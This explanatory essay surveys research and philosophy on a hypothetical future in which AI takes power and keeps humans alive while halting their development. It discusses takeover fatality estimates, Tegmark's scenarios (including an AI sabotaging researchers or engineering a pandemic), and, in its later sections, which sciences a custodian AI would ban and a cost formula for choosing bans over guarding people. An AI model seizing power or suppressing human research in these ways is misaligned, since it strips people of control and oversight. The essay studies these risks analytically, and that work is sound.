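# Frozen Human Development Under AI Custody

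## What would frozen human development under an AI look like?

Frozen human development under AI custody is a hypothetical future in which AI takes power from humanity and leaves people alive, but their development stops. AI custody means that the survivors live under a custodian, one or more AIs that hold decisive power and do not answer to them. Frozen development means a lasting halt to growth in some or all of knowledge, technology, population and moral understanding. The idea belongs partly to research on how advanced AI might escape human control and partly to the philosophy of existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "permanent stagnation" as a separate class of existential catastrophe.

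Public discussion of AI risk tends not to separate extinction from loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and notes that some people mean only extinction by it while others include humanity's loss of control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20% but says that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Humanity's survival in permanent custody would count as doom in some of these estimates but not in others.

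None of this describes present systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judges that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

### Why some researchers expect survivors

A misaligned AI has goals that depart from what its developers intended. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers how many people would die if such AIs took over. He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while going egregiously against their developers' intentions and without being controlled by any other human group. He excludes cases where the AIs acquire power through deals with humans that they largely honour.

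If an AI takes over, Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that humans go extinct within 300 years. He also expects about 50% of the people alive at the time to die. That figure averages futures in which nearly everyone survives with futures in which everyone dies. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains his reasoning in three parts.

- The takeover itself may kill people, because mass death makes it easier to win or to hold on to power. Greenblatt guesses that this kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
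- The AI's industrial expansion afterwards may boil the oceans or wreck the biosphere. He gives this a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, and a 15% chance of killing everyone.
- The AI may actively want to kill people, or to alter them so much that the change amounts to death. He gives this an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

The extinction figures add up to roughly 25%. In the other three quarters of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people who die is about half.

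The argument that some humans would survive rests mostly on how few resources it would take to keep them alive. An AI with no motive to spare humans would kill them as a by-product of its expansion. But Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would slow that expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and that the delay would lose the AI well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning copies of their minds running on computers, might take a trillionth. Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough. He thinks it about 85% likely that some such motive exists, either because the AI cares slightly about people or because someone else, such as aliens it meets later, would give it something in return for keeping them. If the motive exists, he puts the chance that it still fails at 20%, because the AI might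 be too impatient to accept any delay, several AIs might be racing each other, or the AI might never get round to so small a priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to keep people alive.

Survival in this sense can be grim. Greenblatt's AI might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter.

A second, simpler reason to expect survivors is that killing every human is hard. According to an analysis in Scientific American, even a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to revive the species, though the analysis still rated pandemics a plausible extinction threat. This difficulty matters more during the takeover than afterward, because a custodian that already holds all the power has plenty of time to find the people it missed.

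Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an indifferent AI would leave any human survivors. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argued that such an AI would use the biosphere and the sun for energy, and would also have reason to remove a species that had just shown it could build a superintelligence and might build a rival one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the AI would gain perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or helping aliens.

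Soares's reply addresses the AI's motive for keeping humans and does not dispute how many resources that would take. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a weak preference about humans would interact with everything else the AI wants, rather than being satisfied separately with a small share of its resources. People who love nature would still, given the power, eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to make changes too. "Caring about people" can also mean many things, most of which do not lead to real humans living lives they would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might survive, but in *So there's at least a chance of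 AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

The two sides roughly agree about the resources an AI would need to spare humanity, but disagree about the psychology of minds that nobody has built. Greenblatt's figures and Soares's confident view are both guesses. Neither man has estimated how often survivors would end up frozen, although Soares said in the same comment thread that he gives low odds to a humanity "shackled forever to a low tech level". Another commenter replied that it would take an AI few resources to spare people from low technology too.

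If giving humans advanced tools takes only slightly more resources than feeding them, stinginess is a poor explanation for a freeze. The custodian would need some other reason to want one, or would have to care about people in a way that happened to leave out their development. The second possibility is the kind of distorted caring that Soares describes. If his argument is right, humans are less likely to survive, and any who do are more likely to have their development frozen.

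### Four kinds of growth

Knowledge, technology, population and moral understanding are easily treated as one thing called progress, because they have mostly grown together for the past few centuries, but one can stop growing while the others continue. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen futures in some detail, and several are useful examples of this.

In Max Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator scenario, an AI runs society and gives people whatever technology they ask for. Their tools keep improving, but human discovery halts. Science becomes a hobby because everyone knows the AI has already found the answers. His Protector God scenario is nearly the reverse. The AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it may hold back human inventions so that its own technology stays far enough ahead to remain hidden. Historians, pure mathematicians and moral philosophers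 could carry on as before.

Population growth can also be the only thing that stops. The Benevolent Dictator limits births for sustainability, which annoys people who want large families. This can also happen without an AI imposing it. Tegmark retells Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which a large group within a highly inventive society lives almost wholly in virtual reality, loses interest in having physical children, and dies out.

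An AI could freeze the moral code people live under without freezing their moral understanding. Among their examples of an AI that cares about humans in the wrong way, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether it might govern with the values of the 2020s, however much those values chafe as people grow wiser over tens of thousands of years. Knowledge, technology and population could all increase under such a regime, and people may come to see what is wrong with its moral code, as abolitionists did in slave-holding societies. To stop moral understanding itself, the AI would have to shape what people come to believe. In another of the examples, which comes closer to that, the AI lets humanity change but steers people towards its own preferences, and they would have much more trouble noticing that anything was wrong.

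All four can also stop together without anyone suffering. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except the taste for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They do not think this is plausible, but use it to show how much difference one missing value can make.

### Tegmark's scenarios

Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes each of Tegmark's twelve futures in a line or two. Humanity is gone by the end of three of them (Conquerors, Descendants, Self-destruction). In Libertarian Utopia, people and superintelligent machines coexist under property rights. In Egalitarian Utopia, humans share a world without property, and in Enslaved God, humans keep the AI confined and use what it invents. Benevolent Dictator and Protector God appeared above. The remaining four are the clearest examples of frozen development.

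The Gatekeeper is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It watches for attempts and might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination, then discourage or distract researchers who persist, and as a last resort sabotage their work, for example by erasing their memories of it. It would not intervene in anything else, even if people caused great suffering or went extinct. Tegmark writes that humans might stay in charge of their own affairs more or less indefinitely, perhaps even as life spreads through the cosmos. He adds that if this spread requires superintelligence, the Gatekeeper would trap them in the Solar System.

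In Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas. It provides food, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark writes that this situation could also arise from a friendly AI whose designers told it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. The AI confines them to a "happiness factory" of virtual reality and recreational drugs and uses the rest of the Earth for other things.

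In Tegmark's 1984 scenario, humans rather than an AI run a worldwide surveillance state, which bans certain kinds of AI research and deletes the idea of superintelligence from the records. Power lies in the bureaucracy, whose rules nobody can change, and Tegmark supposes that the state could last for many millennia. Occasionally someone is born who dreams of a society where knowledge can grow, but they learn to keep quiet about it.

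In Tegmark's "reversion" scenario, an AI engineers a pandemic that cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science. Its robots raze the cities, teach the survivors early medieval farming, and block every attempt to recreate modern technology. Once people have forgotten that technology, the AI destroys itself. Tegmark thinks this would keep human development frozen for more than a thousand years but doubts that it could last indefinitely.

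The table sorts Tegmark's scenarios by the four kinds of growth, which he did not do himself. It is based on his descriptions and marks where they don't cover a kind of growth.

| Scenario | Who enforces it | Knowledge | Technology | Population | Moral understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | An AI | Stops in AI research, grows elsewhere | Stops short of superintelligence and anything that needs it | Can grow, perhaps only within the Solar System | Can grow |
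| Zookeeper | An AI | Probably stops | Stops in human hands | Stays at whatever number the AI wants | Silent |
| 1984 | A human bureaucracy | Stops | Stops on the path to superintelligence | Silent | Stops, at least in law |
| Reversion | Nobody, once the AI is gone | Collapses, then stops | Falls to an early medieval level | Collapses, may partly recover | Silent |

Only the Gatekeeper and the Zookeeper are cases of AI custody, and they are very different. A citizen under the Gatekeeper could live a full life in a changing society and never learn there was a limit.

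### Poverty, small shares and lost control

People easily mistake a freeze for other misfortunes, most obviously poverty. Poverty describes how much people have at a given time, whereas a freeze means that people have stopped developing. Seventeenth-century England was poor by any modern measure, but it was still developing, as Isaac Newton's work there shows. The inmates of the happiness factory are healthy and entertained, but their development has stopped.

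A cap on resources is harder to distinguish from a freeze. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects humanity to keep only a sliver of the reachable universe but to face no other restriction on its quality of life. Even a billionth of the roughly 4 billion galaxies he counts as reachable would be about four galaxies. Science, art and moral argument could develop within that share for a very long time. The cap would eventually limit population and computing, though much later than a freeze would, and it would not directly limit other kinds of growth.

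A freeze in human development is different from permanent disempowerment, the term writers on AI use for a future in which humans survive but never regain a say over most resources or over how the world is run. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that almost every individual already lives without such a say, and that a world under AI management might feel little different to most people. That seems right about individual lives. But those powerless individuals have belonged to societies that kept discovering and building things, and this would not necessarily stop if humans lost control. A freeze also doesn't require the loss of all control, as the Gatekeeper's self-governing humans show. People who have lost control, though, cannot end a freeze if their custodian decides on one.

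It helps to set the other misfortunes aside and suppose that the custodian feeds people, cures their illnesses and keeps them from killing one another. It will do the same for their children, who will know and build no more than their parents did. What is lost in this case, and how much does it matter?

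## Does permanent stagnation count as an existential catastrophe?

Nick Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe has always included some futures in which people survive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he counted a loss of potential only if it was both drastic and permanent, so he excluded any disaster that humanity could recover from, even a worldwide dark age.

He sorted the risks into four classes, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

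- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunch:** human life continues, but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
- **Shriek:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
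- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilization arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

Frozen development most resembles a crunch. Bostrom thought a crunch could happen if society collapsed and the survivors found the easy coal and oil gone, or if posthuman technology proved too hard to build. It could also come from a static world order, such as a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion. He gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a familiar example. Progress might also stop without a world government, since it has stood still or gone backwards in many places for long periods. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and he advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

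In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom dropped these names and measured every outcome against technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the feasible maximum. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity, but in a way that can't be repaired and yields only a small part of the possible value. Humanity may also reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

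Permanent stagnation comes in three kinds, and an AI could cause any of them. In an unrecovered collapse, civilization permanently loses much of its present capability. Tegmark's reversion scenario, in which an AI returns the survivors to medieval farming, would be an example if it lasted. In plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity, perhaps somewhat above today's level, as it might under a Gatekeeper that forbids only superintelligence. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers in an endless cycle. A custodian could bring this about by causing a collapse whenever people came close to building a rival. Bostrom has argued that plateaus tend to break, which makes a permanent one less likely but doesn't change how to classify it.

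### Does the AI count as part of humanity?

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes a superintelligent custodian built on Earth. If the custodian reaches technological maturity, then humanity in his sense has reached it, even if every living person still depends on pre-industrial farming. The case then no longer counts as permanent stagnation. It is flawed realization if the AI achieves only a small part of the possible value, and it may be no catastrophe at all if the AI achieves much more.

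Bostrom noticed a version of this problem in 2002. In a footnote to his list of crunches, he considered a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and wrote that this would be a shriek unless the AI was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. (The footnote has "whimper" where the context calls for "crunch", apparently a slip.) But in another footnote he described posthumanity as something "we might one day be able to become", and people would not have become an AI that took power from them. On that description, frozen development under AI custody would be a crunch however capable the AI was. The classification mattered for his estimates because he gave shrieks a substantial probability and crunches a small one.

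Suppose an AI keeps a few billion people at the living standard of the 2020s forever and takes the rest of the reachable universe for itself. It might fill the galaxies with conscious minds that lead rich lives, make discoveries and argue about ethics, or with machinery that feels nothing. The people on Earth live the same lives either way. If the AI counts as part of humanity, the first outcome may not be a catastrophe. The second is a flawed realization, much like one that Bostrom described in 2013, in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds. The freeze on Earth barely affects either verdict, because a few billion people are such a small part of the total.

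If only humans and their descendants count, both futures are permanent stagnation. This definition accounts for the loss of human development, but it gives the same label to a universe full of happy minds and a dead one. Anyone who thinks non-human minds can matter will find that hard to accept. The definition also requires a rule about who counts as a descendant. An uploaded person who has rebuilt her own mind many times may have less in common with today's people than an AI trained on their writing does.

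The choice matters because permanent stagnation, unlike flawed realization, is a descriptive class. One can tell whether a society has stagnated by comparing its abilities with the feasible maximum, but judging whether its maturity is flawed requires deciding what is valuable and estimating how much of it the society achieves. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that this takes a value judgement. Two people with opposed moral views could agree that the humans on Earth had stagnated and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

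The narrower meaning of "humanity" seems better for studying a freeze in human development, because it lets researchers identify the loss without judging everything else the AI does. It can't show that the future as a whole is bad. It also doesn't remove value judgements, since Bostrom made one when he listed stagnation as a catastrophe.

The difficulty disappears if the custodian never reaches technological maturity either, because humanity then stagnates in both senses of the word. Tegmark's Gatekeeper may never develop more technology than its task requires, and the AI in his reversion scenario destroys itself.

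### Ord's classes

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classifies catastrophes by what humanity becomes locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). His test is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, rather than technological maturity. Like Bostrom, he excludes temporary setbacks, and he states explicitly that the book is not about "new dark ages".

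Under this scheme, most cases of frozen development would have to be classed as dystopias. Even Tegmark's reversion scenario may not count as a collapse, because its survivors farm. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of research on existential risk, says that Ord reserves the term "collapse" for a permanent return to life without agriculture.

But a comfortable freeze is an odd sort of dystopia, because its inhabitants are healthy and live well. It is hard to say that their world has little or no value, so it counts as a dystopia only by comparison with what might have been. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a world where everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might still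 call that a dystopia because most of the attainable value would be missing. People who judge a society by how its members live would call it a success.

Ord further divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but it persists because nobody can change it alone. The EA Forum entry retells the blogger Scott Alexander's example of a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. In an enforced dystopia, only some people want the world, and they impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have but are mistaken about its value.

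AI custody could fit any of these three descriptions, or none. If people want to resume their development and the custodian stops them, the dystopia is enforced. If several AIs hold one another to a ban on human research that none of them would choose alone, it is undesired. A custodian that persuaded its population to like the arrangement would turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one without restoring anything people had lost. The Gatekeeper case fits none of the three if its humans never learn of the limit, since they can neither want nor reject it.

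In chapter 5 of *The Precipice*, Ord's examples of dystopia include a world that completely renounces further technological progress. He includes it because natural disasters would then be sure to destroy humanity eventually. This is a good reason to worry about people giving up technology on their own, but a weak reason to worry about AI custody, since a capable custodian could deflect asteroids for them. If humanity is frozen but well protected, the objection has to rest on its lost potential.

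### Whose idea of potential?

Cremer and Kemp think this idea of lost potential depends on a view of the good future that most people don't share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living beyond the human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of extra people who could come into existence. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now.

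Cremer and Kemp describe a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts that future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find counterintuitive. They are probably right, although their evidence is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, only some of whom are total utilitarians. They have no survey of public opinion on permanent stagnation, and they call for more research on what people want from the far future. Some people do find the prospect attractive. H.F., a writer on the EA Forum, favoured a world in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years without advanced AI, but added in 2024 that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic.

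Bostrom classes both permanent stagnation and extinction as existential disasters. He never called them equally bad, but his practical advice treats them alike. In 2002 he proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Neither a billion comfortable years of stagnation nor nuclear extinction is okay by this rule, so someone who followed it literally would have no reason to prefer stagnation. That seems wrong, because extinction destroys the same potential and all the comfortable lives as well.

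Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of extinction from the question of which societies are good. They also object to defining the subject as Earth-originating intelligent life, because researchers can ask existing humans, but not hypothetical posthumans, what sort of future they would like. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the EA Forum, likewise proposes separating the risk of plateauing from the risks of extinction and collapse, because many more moral theories agree that extinction and collapse are bad.

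### What child mortality does and does not prove

Cremer and Kemp go further, writing that people who value virtue, freedom or equality may see nothing abhorrent in a long-term future without industrialization. The obvious reply is that many children would die in such a future. Freethink's *How child mortality fell from 40% to 3.7% in 200 years* reports that about four in ten children died before the age of five at the start of that period. ACOUP's *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part II* (2025), an essay on a history blog, explains that the pattern of mortality barely changed from one pre-modern society to another, and that even extremely wealthy aristocrats could do little to keep their children alive. A fairer distribution of wealth would not have saved many of these children, because nobody had the means to save them.

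That is a strong argument against freezing humanity before industrialization, but a much weaker one against freezing it at today's level. Crooked Timber's *Occasional reason to be cheerful* (2026) points out that a baby born today in Afghanistan, Niger or the Democratic Republic of the Congo has better odds of survival than one born in George III's England. At the current worldwide rate, about one child in 27 would still die before age five, but humanity could save many of them by spreading the medicine it already has. The argument would have no force if the custodian cured every illness.

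Parents in 1800 knew they wanted their children to live, but they could not have asked for antibiotics. If someone had offered them peace and enough to eat in exchange for fixing their technology in place forever, they could not have known how much they were giving up. People today may be just as unable to judge what they would lose through permanent stagnation, perhaps including things they do not yet know they should want.

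### Option value

Bostrom based an argument on this kind of ignorance in 2013. He wrote that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may be unable even to imagine the best futures. If so, it is very valuable to preserve, and preferably improve, humanity's ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. It could persuade someone who is not a transhumanist but thinks transhumanists might be right.

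Suppose someone is evenly split between two moral views. On one, a comfortable freeze is worth 1 unit and further development would add nothing. On the other, the freeze is still worth 1 but a future that stays open is worth 100. If humanity survives, the open future is worth 50.5 on average, so it beats the freeze even with a 90% risk of extinction. That result depends almost entirely on the 100, which is the number Bostrom's critics dispute. Cremer and Kemp observe that methods for weighing moral theories against each other tend to give the same answer as total utilitarianism once very large future populations are counted.

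The argument is more convincing without the numbers. A permanent freeze takes away a society's choice about whether to develop. Someone unsure whether development matters therefore has a reason to avoid a freeze, though not necessarily if avoiding it means accepting a 90% risk of extinction.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that keeping options open is as neutral as it sounds. People want to preserve only the options for good futures, so they need some idea of what is good before deciding which options to protect. Cremer and Kemp raise the same difficulty for Ord, who wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a minimum first and then hold a "long reflection", a safe period for working out what its potential is. If people don't yet know what their potential is, it is unclear how they can tell what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp allow that extinction may be an exception, since most people would agree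 to avoid it.

A permanent freeze on all four kinds of growth can reasonably be considered another exception. Even people who do not know which future is best can see that they lose something if they can neither find out nor act on the answer. This gives someone who is morally uncertain a good reason to count such a freeze as an existential catastrophe, though a lesser one than extinction. The case is weaker if a custodian stops only some technologies and leaves people free to think and to choose among many ways of living. If the custodian keeps learning about ethics and would lift the freeze once it saw good reason to, Earth-originating intelligent life can still choose its future, although the people living under the freeze cannot.

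### How drastic is drastic?

Another criticism concerns the word "terminal", which Bostrom uses for the severity of existential risks. In a version of his typology published with Milan Ćirković in 2008, an event is terminal if it kills people or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. Torres (2015) objected in *A New Typology of Risks* that people can survive some disasters that meet this definition. Torres would reserve the word for extinction, which either happens or does not, and treat the harm from survivable disasters as a matter of degree.

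Torres nevertheless accepted that the worst survivable disasters should be called "existential". Humanity could neither recover from them nor use what it learned to avoid the next one. A permanent worldwide tyranny might also prevent future lives worth living as effectively as extinction would.

A comfortable freeze is permanent, but its people have lives worth living, and their quality of life may even be higher than ours, so the 2008 wording would not make it terminal. In 2002 Bostrom had instead asked whether a disaster radically reduces people's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". Custody would meet that test for a frustrated scientist, but might not for her grandchildren if the custodian had brought them up to want nothing it could not provide. Only a definition based on lost potential reliably covers the grandchildren.

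Such a definition needs a threshold, but as Cremer and Kemp complain, neither Bostrom nor Ord specifies how much potential must disappear before the loss counts as existential. Torres treats survivable harm as a spectrum, which suits frozen development better than a sharp boundary. A custodian that forbids one dangerous machine does far less damage than one that forbids physics, unless so much else depends on that machine that banning it does nearly as much damage.

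## Which science and technology would a security-minded AI suppress?

How much human development a custodian would stop depends on its motive. It might fear that people will build something that can defeat it. It might want the matter and energy that a growing humanity would use. Or it might prefer people as they are now.

### Security, resources and preservation

Soares pointed out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival, which gives the first one a security motive. His institute, MIRI, lists this "competition for control" separately from an AI's desire for resources. Soares and MIRI both treat the danger as a reason for an AI to kill everyone, but an AI with some reason to spare people could remove it by taking away their ability to build another superintelligence.

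The resource motive is weak at today's population, since Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would take almost none of the AI's resources. Population growth would strengthen it, because a custodian willing to support 8 billion people might refuse to support 8 billion billion. It would then limit the total resources people could use, but would have little reason to care what they learned within that limit.

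The effects of a preservation motive are the hardest to predict because they depend on which features of humanity the AI values. An AI that values human bodies would forbid genetic enhancement and uploading but might allow physics research, while one that values the way people lived in the 2020s might stop almost all science and technology. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AI might make a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. Such an AI could alter humanity before freezing its development.

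The table works out what each motive would lead an AI to stop.

| Motive | Knowledge | Technology | Population | Moral understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Stops in fields that could produce a rival or a weapon | Stops wherever the tools are dangerous | Can grow, if the AI can watch everyone | Mostly free to grow |
| Resources | Grows, except where research needs vast amounts of energy or matter | Improves, but on a limited scale | Stops | Free to grow |
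| Preservation | Depends on what the AI values | Stops where it would change people | Probably stays near the number the AI prefers | Stops if the AI values present beliefs |

These motives can conflict. An AI that wanted to save matter would favor uploading, because uploads need far fewer resources than bodies. An AI that worried about rivals would see uploading as a threat, and one that wanted to preserve humans as they are would object that uploading destroys what it is trying to keep.

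### How far a narrow ban would spread

Of these motives, only security gives an AI a direct reason to stop people from learning things. The damage would depend on how many harmless projects need the same tools as the dangerous ones.

AI research would probably be the first target. The custodian could limit the size of computers, a fairly narrow rule that would spare phones and hospital scanners but hurt climate science, astronomy and drug discovery, which also use large computers. As researchers found more efficient methods, they could build an equally capable AI with less computing, so a computer that was safe in one decade might be dangerous in the next. The custodian would then have to keep lowering the limit or ban the search for better methods. But much of that search is statistics and the mathematics of optimization, which people also use to analyse medical trials and schedule trains.

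Chip making would be easier to police than mathematics, because advanced chips come from a few enormous factories. Closing those factories would push computing below its present level as existing chips wore out. Within a few decades, scientists would be unable to repeat work that is routine today.

Uploading and cognitive enhancement are dangerous to a custodian because they shrink its advantage over people. Nesov lists advantages that AIs have apart from intelligence, such as faster thought, learning in parallel, and copying minds easily. Uploaded people would share at least some of these. A single upload with a large computer might threaten a custodian that 8 billion biological people could not. Uploads might also threaten other people. In their online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that digitises humanity and leaves it alone, after which the first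 people to master the digital environment make themselves permanent dictators.

A ban on human enhancement would threaten harmless research across most of neuroscience. Doctors need to understand memory to treat dementia, and a drug that restores a failing memory might also sharpen a healthy one. Brain implants for paralysed patients require engineers to read signals from living brains, which is also a step towards enhancement. An AI custodian could permit these treatments and forbid only their use on healthy people, but it would then have to watch every clinic.

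Biology is a less obvious threat to an AI than to a human government, because a pathogen can't infect a computer. A custodian would worry about pathogens only if it wanted people alive or still needed their work. It would have more reason to worry about people using biology to make things. MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, because they can run experiments and build infrastructure far faster than human-sized equipment. People who mastered the same methods would gain some of that speed. But reading and editing genes also gives people new vaccines, hardier crops and treatments for inherited disease. A ban on gene editing would end a large part of medical research, even if the custodian handed out its own cures.

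Self-replicating machines would let a small group become powerful very quickly. If every machine copied itself once a week, one machine would become about a billion in thirty weeks, so a custodian that noticed late might face a serious opponent. MIRI warns that an AI expanding in this way could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through heat and waste, and people could presumably do the same by accident.

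The scope of a ban on self-replication would be hard to define, because factories already make parts for other factories and the world economy reproduces itself with human help. A custodian might allow automation as long as some essential step required a person. This rule would leave most materials science and chemistry intact, but it would deny people the cheapest way to build very large things, including some scientific instruments.

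Spaceflight matters to a custodian mainly because it puts people out of reach. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A distant colony would have time to do forbidden research before anyone on Earth found out. It could also claim matter and energy that the custodian wanted for itself. Banning human spaceflight would do little direct harm to science if the custodian launched telescopes and weather satellites on request. Or the custodian could allow human spaceflight and send an AI guard with every ship.

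A security freeze would therefore affect some fields much more than others. Historians, moral philosophers and naturalists could continue their work, though they might lose their computers. Experimental scientists would lose the most, because each ban would remove tools that other fields rely on. The human population could keep growing, at least until further growth required leaving the Solar System.

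Moral inquiry could lead people to conclude that AI custody is unjust and that they should resist it. An AI that could easily defeat any uprising could ignore this conclusion, but a weaker one might protect itself by censoring the arguments for it.

### Would a much stronger AI bother?

All these bans are based on the assumption that people could endanger their custodian. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that a superintelligence with a large enough lead could look after people and keep them harmless with extra infrastructure that took only a fraction of the resources already assigned to them. Unlike farmers, who gain from keeping animals in poor conditions, it would gain nothing from treating humans badly because it would have no practical use for them. It would only have reason to ration matter and computing.

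Nesov's argument depends on the AI caring about humanity at least slightly. In the comments, he gives a 20% chance of extinction, perhaps a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and about a 1% chance that an AI warps humanity against what people would want on reflection, given their limited resources. An unwanted freeze seems to belong in that 1%. In almost all of the remaining 77% or so, humans would have a tiny share of the universe but could develop freely within it. He doesn't derive these numbers, but they show how unlikely he thinks a freeze is.

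Soares had argued that killing people would be much easier than building a system to catch them as they tried to evade it. A commenter replied that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with what the humans themselves consume. A rough estimate supports the commenter. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* explores what would follow if AI could do expert work on the same amount of power. At that power, one AI guard for each of 8 billion people would need 160 billion watts, which is roughly a twentieth of the world's present electricity supply and far less than a trillionth of the sun's output.

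Guards of this kind could let people study almost anything and intervene only when someone was about to do something dangerous. A biologist could edit genes all her life without interference. The custodian would control a few actions, which requires much less suppression than controlling equipment or knowledge.

Nesov also expects a superintelligence to reach technological maturity long before it finishes spreading through the universe. Once it reached maturity, no human discovery could surprise it, because it would already know how to build everything important. Humanity's small share of resources would be a further safeguard. If people built a superintelligence, it would have perhaps a billionth of the custodian's computing power and no better methods.

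Nesov's "harmless" is less generous than it first appears, because people might lack direct access to the physical world, perhaps living as minds inside the custodian's computers. He says this would not require sinister changes to how they think. In a later essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he argues that their decisions could still be their own, just as people make their own decisions while obeying the laws of physics. He may be right, and moral understanding could certainly grow there. But a physicist in such a world could not test a theory about the physical world unless the custodian ran the experiment or lent her the equipment. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, would also count people as dead if the AI uploaded them without their consent and they would still object on reflection. For anyone who keeps a body, the custodian would have to rely on guards.

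### When a ban would still be cheaper

A ban also requires monitoring, but it makes the custodian's job easier. Guards can recognize a chip factory more easily than they can judge whether a new piece of mathematics will lead to a rival AI.

A simple comparison shows when that would matter. Suppose the custodian measures everything as a share of its total resources.

- *m* is the cost of monitoring free people, and *b* is the cost of enforcing a ban.
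- *p* is the chance that free people defeat it, and *q* is the chance that they do so under the ban.
- *L* is what it would lose if they succeeded.
- *v* is the value it places on the human development that the ban would end.

The ban is the better choice for the custodian when

*v* < (*m* − *b*) + (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

Christiano wrote in his exchange with Soares that a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it. Suppose the custodian spent a full trillionth on guarding against humans (*m*) and still had a one-in-a-billion chance (*p*) of losing everything (*L* = 1), while a ban would use no resources and remove the risk entirely. It would then choose the ban if it valued human development at less than about a billionth of its resources. Almost all of that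 threshold comes from the remaining risk, since guarding adds only a trillionth.

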